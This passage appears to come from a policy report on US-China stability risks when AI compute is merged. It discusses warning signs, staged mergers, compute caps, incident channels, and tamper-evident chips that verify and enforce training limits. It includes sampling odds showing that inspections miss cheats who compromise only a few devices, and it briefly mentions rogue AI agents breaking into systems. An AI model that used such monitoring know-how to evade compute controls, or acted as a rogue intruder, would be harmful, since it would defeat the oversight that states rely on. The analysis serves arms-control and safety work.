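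Uncertainty can also keep the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* notes that models of commitment problems usually assume that states know how power will shift. In its model, states must estimate future shifts from their past and present capabilities, and war is less common than in the standard models. In the bargaining example, likewise, a state certain of the shift would attack, but one that thinks it only 20% likely would wait. Because uncertainty restrains leaders who would otherwise be sure of a danger but also endangers states that have done nothing, its overall effect in compute mergers depends on whether leaders start out alarmed.

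### When warning helps and when it harms

Better warning does not always reduce the risk of war. Early notice lets a rival check what is happening, ask for an explanation, or reach an agreement before anyone has to act. But it also gives the rival time to prepare an attack to prevent the merger, which would be most useful before the merged project becomes powerful. The satellite data that help a rival judge the size of a project also show where its data centres are.

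Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of discovering and attacking a secret merger, whether or not the merger is dangerous. If mergers are open, the rival never attacks a harmless one but has a 30% chance of attacking a dangerous one. Openness then reduces the risk of attack as long as fewer than one merger in six (5% ÷ 30%) is dangerous. Most mergers would probably bring only modest gains in capability, which favours openness. Rivals find secrecy alarming because a government has a motive to hide a merger that really would threaten them.

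Poor warning can make a rival more impatient. If its leaders expect to learn of a merger only after it is complete, they may act on weaker evidence, for the same reason that the nervous opponents Schelling described made their warning systems more sensitive. A merging government could reduce this pressure by giving early notice of its plans, but only if the rival believed the notice.

### A watch list

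No single sign below would show that a dangerous merger was under way. Two or three appearing at the same time would be much stronger evidence if an ordinary business deal or outage was unlikely to explain them all. The notice periods are rough estimates.

| Sign | Notice before the capacity is usable | What would be alarming |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres | One to 3.6 years | Several very large sites with no commercial customers and no credible public purpose |
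| Grid requests and on-site power | Months to years | Much more power than the announced chips need, with no explanation from the owner |
| Fibre between sites | Months, or none if the cables exist | Very fast new links between the training sites of companies that compete |
| Chip deliveries | Weeks to six months | A government order that sends other buyers' chips to one project |
| Leases and rental prices | About a month, or none if secret | A large share of the market disappears at once and no known customer is expanding |
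| Loss of service | None | Customers of several companies lose capacity for weeks while the data centres keep running |
| Emergency powers | Weeks, unless classified | Compulsory transfer of computing capacity to a single laboratory |
| Research and staff | Months | Several competitors stop publishing together and their staff move to one secure project |
| Unreleased models | Uncertain | Laboratories stop releasing models while their compute grows and their work for the armed forces expands |
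| A rival's spying | Uncertain | Intruders move from copying models to gaining control of power and cooling systems |
| A rival's forces | Hours to weeks | A military alert coincides with the dispersal of its own computing equipment and the evacuation of its staff |

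## Measures that could make a large shift less dangerous

A government can rarely tell a dangerous merger from a harmless one, so reducing the incentive to attack may be safer than relying on better warnings. Four types of measure each address one premise of the argument for attack: making the shift in power smaller or slower (P1), helping rivals see and understand it (P2), making promises credible (P3), and making attack less attractive (P4). A government could adopt some of these measures alone. Those that would most reassure a rival depend on agreements that the United States and China are far from reaching, and in some cases on chips that were only a proposal in 2025.

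### Making the shift smaller or slower

A government could carry out a merger in stages. Pooling the compute of the five best-supplied American developers would multiply the largest project's compute by 3.5, a gain of 10.9 months. If the government pooled it in four equal steps over a year, each step would enlarge the project by 37% and gain 2.7 months. The project would end up just as large, but its rival would have a year to adapt or negotiate. In the bargaining model, a loss of power that caused war when it was sudden could happen peacefully when spread over four steps. But the government could abandon the schedule and merge the rest at once, so the rival would need a way to check each step.

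Limits on compute would reduce the shift itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss caps on model size, training data, and the number of operations in a training run. They also discuss a cap on all the compute a state deploys, which other states could verify by tracking the chip supply chain. But a national cap would not restrain a merger between laboratories in one country, because the merger leaves the national total unchanged. A cap on the operations in each training run would work better, because a merger helps most with very large runs.

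A capped project could still use its spare compute to find better algorithms. If software efficiency doubles every six months, then after two years a training run of fixed size achieves what would have taken 16 times the compute at the start. With 3.5 times the compute, a merged project might improve its algorithms 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as a single laboratory. After two years, its software would be roughly 3 to 11 times as efficient as the single laboratory's, even if both obeyed the cap. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this weakness and suggest capping what models can do instead, but that would need tests that a dishonest developer could not fool.

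Sharing the gains would let a merger go ahead without leaving the rival as far behind. If a merger lengthened a four-month lead to nine months, the leader could restore the old gap by giving its rival access to each new model four months after completing it. The main objection is that the leader would give up most of what the merger had added to the quality of its models, though it could still run more copies.

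In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller warns that sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. He thinks rewards tend to work best when they last only as long as the other side behaves well. That condition protects the leader, but a rival that could lose access at any moment would gain little security.

### Advance notice of large mergers

Governments could agree to tell each other about large mergers before they happen. The agreement would need a threshold, or it would cover thousands of ordinary business deals. For example, it could require notice of any transfer that increases the compute under one management by more than 27%, which equals three months of growth at the latest world rate. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would be well above this threshold, but the Colossus 1 lease, which added 13–23% to Anthropic's compute, would fall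 below it. To stop companies from splitting a large transfer into small ones, the threshold could apply to the total transferred in a year.

Each government would first have to learn of the deals itself. American antitrust filings would reveal large company mergers but not most leases, so a notice system would need new reporting rules for leases in the United States and similar rules in China.

Notice would make cheating riskier, although a state that planned a dangerous merger would have the strongest reason not to announce it. In the earlier example, a warning system gave 98 false alarms for every 16 hidden mergers it detected. If half the false alarms came from business deals that governments now announced, 49 would remain, and a warning would be right 25% of the time instead of 14%. Rivals would then have more reason to take an unexplained warning seriously, which should deter some cheating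 but would also make the remaining false alarms more dangerous.

### Where official talks stand

The United States and China have begun to build a system for telling each other about AI incidents, but not about mergers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), their first attempt went badly at talks in Switzerland in 2024, where Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as a trap. The two countries nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

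Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led a first round of talks in the United States. After a summit in Washington the same month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

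The announcements do not say what counts as an incident or who would answer a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Even a channel limited to incidents could help after a merger, because a government could use it to explain that an intrusion by a rogue agent was not the start of an attack.

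Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The summit produced no major breakthrough, although by China's account both sides promised an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November (the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

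After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for keeping AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but an unwritten understanding that neither side could verify would do little to reassure a government that already feared its rival.

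None of these talks limits compute, and the United States was reducing China's access to it at the same time. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China threatened countermeasures. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

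### Inspection and secrecy

Any verified limit on compute has to reconcile inspection with secrecy. In their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reject the idea of an AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspections of nuclear power plants revealed little about the rest of a country's armed forces, whereas checking an advanced AI model would probably expose its algorithms and training data.

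Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Armed forces could run it on separate hardware and isolated networks, or give it technical markers that civilian systems lack. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards and exclude those that ignored them. Companies might join to gain access to government contracts and avoid losing important markets.

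Rockets offer a precedent for this kind of separation. In the early 1960s, military missiles and civilian space rockets were deployed in similar ways, but they became easier to tell apart once armed forces put their missiles in hardened underground silos. If military AI were as easy to tell apart from civilian AI, a merger of civilian data centres might cause less alarm. But a rival might fear the merged project's general abilities more than any particular military system. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the great powers will reach major AI milestones at about the same time, and a merger is most frightening to a rival that doubts this assumption.

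### How hardware-enabled guarantees would work

Aarne and Petrie propose to ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy by building the inspector into the chip. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers seal each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device disables itself.
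2. The guarantee processor monitors what the AI chip does and can issue statements about it that outsiders can verify. A merged project could, for example, prove that none of its training runs had exceeded an agreed size without revealing the model or the data.
3. If states want enforcement as well as verification, the guarantee processor blocks computations that break the agreed rules, such as a training run above the limit.
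4. The device accepts new rules only if all the participating states, or a large majority of them, have approved the update with cryptographic signatures.

Enforcement and shared control of updates matter most for the commitment problem. A state that only verifies its behaviour can stop doing so at any time, but a state whose chips enforce a rule cannot cancel the rule alone. It could make new chips without the mechanism, but this would take time and give others a chance to react. The chips would thus enforce some promises between states, as courts do between companies, but only promises about computation, not promises to share wealth or respect a border.

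Sealed chips could also make it safer for a leader to share its model with a rival. The rival could run the model privately but could not copy its parameters or remove its safeguards. The leader could give up the power to withdraw access later, which would answer the objection that a rival could not rely on shared models.

States could give each other a veto over their AI chips. Each bloc's chips would need a regular operating licence from the other, so either could shut down much of the other's AI. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and expect states to use it mainly as leverage in negotiations. However, if armed forces depended on the chips, each side might be tempted to use its veto first in an unrelated crisis, which would create a first-strike problem that compute mostly lacks today.

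### Trusting the chips and their makers

A state would accept these guarantees only if it trusted the chips, including those its rival had designed or made. Aarne and Petrie suggest joint design, or a device with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. An international body would also have to oversee production, with cameras and representatives of each bloc in the factories. Intrusive inspection would therefore move from data centres to chip factories, which are fewer and hold fewer military secrets.

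Inspectors would examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they examined a share *s* of all devices and a cheat had compromised *n* of them, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If inspectors checked one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 99.3% chance of catching a cheat who had compromised 5,000 devices, a 63% chance if the cheat had compromised 1,000, and only a 0.1% chance if the cheat had compromised one. Sampling therefore protects well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but poorly against the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

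Another gap is that existing chips would lack the mechanism. If every chip sold after a certain date had it and the world's stock continued to grow 2.6-fold a year, older chips would make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. States would have to register these older chips and watch for anyone gathering them into large clusters.

Much of this had not been built when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. Companies had developed some of the security features for commercial use, but rival states had no design they trusted, no international body to oversee production, and no agreed rules. It may also be impossible for a chip to determine whether a computation is dangerous, because the danger often depends on what people do with the result. Aarne and Petrie think states could set up a basic system fairly quickly, but making it highly reliable would take much longer. The system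 would help little in a merger that took a month unless states had already installed it.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Aarne and Petrie distinguish a guarantee about the balance of power from a guarantee of sovereignty. Under the first, no major state may get too far ahead of the others in AI, and caps, sharing and vetoes are ways to ensure this. Under the second, a state may get as far ahead as it can, as long as its AI does not threaten another state's independence, in particular by undermining that other state's nuclear deterrent.

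In the bargaining model, a balance-of-power guarantee limits how far the declining state's chance of victory will fall. A sovereignty guarantee does not change that chance, but it rules out the worst result of defeat. Such a guarantee, if believed, would reduce the declining state's incentive to attack in the same way as a secure nuclear deterrent.

A sovereignty guarantee requires much less of the leader but is much harder to verify. States could ban some known threats, such as advanced missile defence, without special chips, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. Ruling out unforeseen threats would be harder because it would mean monitoring a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could become less far-fetched if AI systems on sealed chips did most of the research. They also imagine drones that verifiably refuse to take part in offensive actions,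 which they count among their most speculative ideas.

A balance-of-power guarantee is easier to check in its simpler forms, but the leader would have to give up much of what it hoped to gain from a merger. The lagging state would still have good reason to insist on one, because if it accepted a sovereignty guarantee instead and the leader later found a new way to defeat its deterrent, the lagging state might by then be too weak to object.

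### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr offers an alternative to threats of sabotage, one that does not depend on new chips. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and probably over a longer time than some advocates expect. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories to make new products. If he is right, no single moment would give one country the power to dominate the others, and there would be no obvious date for a preventive attack.

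His strategy has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest an attempt to subjugate others.
- The United States learns as much as it can about other countries' AI programmes, and improves its ability to identify who is responsible for an attack.
- It continues to invest in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
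- It makes its AI industry and the rest of society resilient, for example by protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and dispersing data centres.

Resilience is the most important of these measures. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a constant threat to strike first. He wants peace in the age of AI to have a similar basis, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

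The earlier estimates mostly support Mazarr's gradual view, because a merger that suddenly multiplied compute by 3.5 might add only about five months of capability. But his argument is a forecast, and he accepts that leaders could behave differently if they saw a single decisive threshold ahead. A forced merger might convince them there was one. His proposals can also conflict. He recommends openness to reassure rivals but suggests concealing parts of the AI industry to protect it, and a rival could mistake concealed data centres for a secret project.

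Frelinger and Mueller rely less on predicting how AI will develop. Their AGI Rideout strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, rather than win the race or slow it down. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which might otherwise encourage aggression.

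Resilience and better attribution can together make sabotage less attractive. In the earlier example, leaders who feared domination saw an expected benefit of 12 units from covert sabotage against an expected cost of 4. If resilience reduced the chance of success from 60% to 40% and better attribution raised the risk of war from 10% to 20%, the expected benefit and cost would both be 8, leaving the attacker no net gain. Mueller considers better attribution desirable under any strategy. He also warns that private companies may resist protective measures that make them less efficient.

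### What each approach asks of the leading state

| Approach | What the leader must do | What the leader can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Balance-of-power guarantee | Accept limits on its AI, share its models, or give rivals a veto | Little of the advantage from a merger |
| Sovereignty guarantee | Give up weapons that threaten a rival's deterrent, and let others verify this | Its economic lead and most of its technological lead |
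| Mazarr's strategy | Promise not to attack rival AI projects, use new capabilities with restraint, and pay for resilience | Its lead and its freedom to merge |
| AGI Rideout | Pay for resilience and for defences against AI-enabled forces | Its lead, its pace, and its freedom to act without an agreement |

The measures that are easiest for the leader to adopt do the least to reassure its rival. The United States could begin AGI Rideout immediately. A more resilient American AI industry would make an attack less likely to succeed, but it would not make China feel safer after an American merger. Resilience of its own would reassure China more, particularly nuclear forces that it was confident could survive. A leader that wanted to avoid a preventive attack would therefore have reason to tolerate some improvements in its rival's defences, even while competing with it in AI.

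Mazarr proposes that the leader promise not to attack. A leader that never intended to strike would give up little by making this promise, and it would address a real danger, because a state with a monopoly on AGI might attack to preserve that monopoly. But a promise alone would not remove the temptation, and Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem.

The more demanding guarantees are harder to agree on because leading and lagging states want to negotiate at different times. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage. The leader has reason to wait, since its bargaining position improves as its lead grows. If the leader merged its compute before the talks produced an agreement, lagging states would have less time to use their leverage and more reason to consider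 force.
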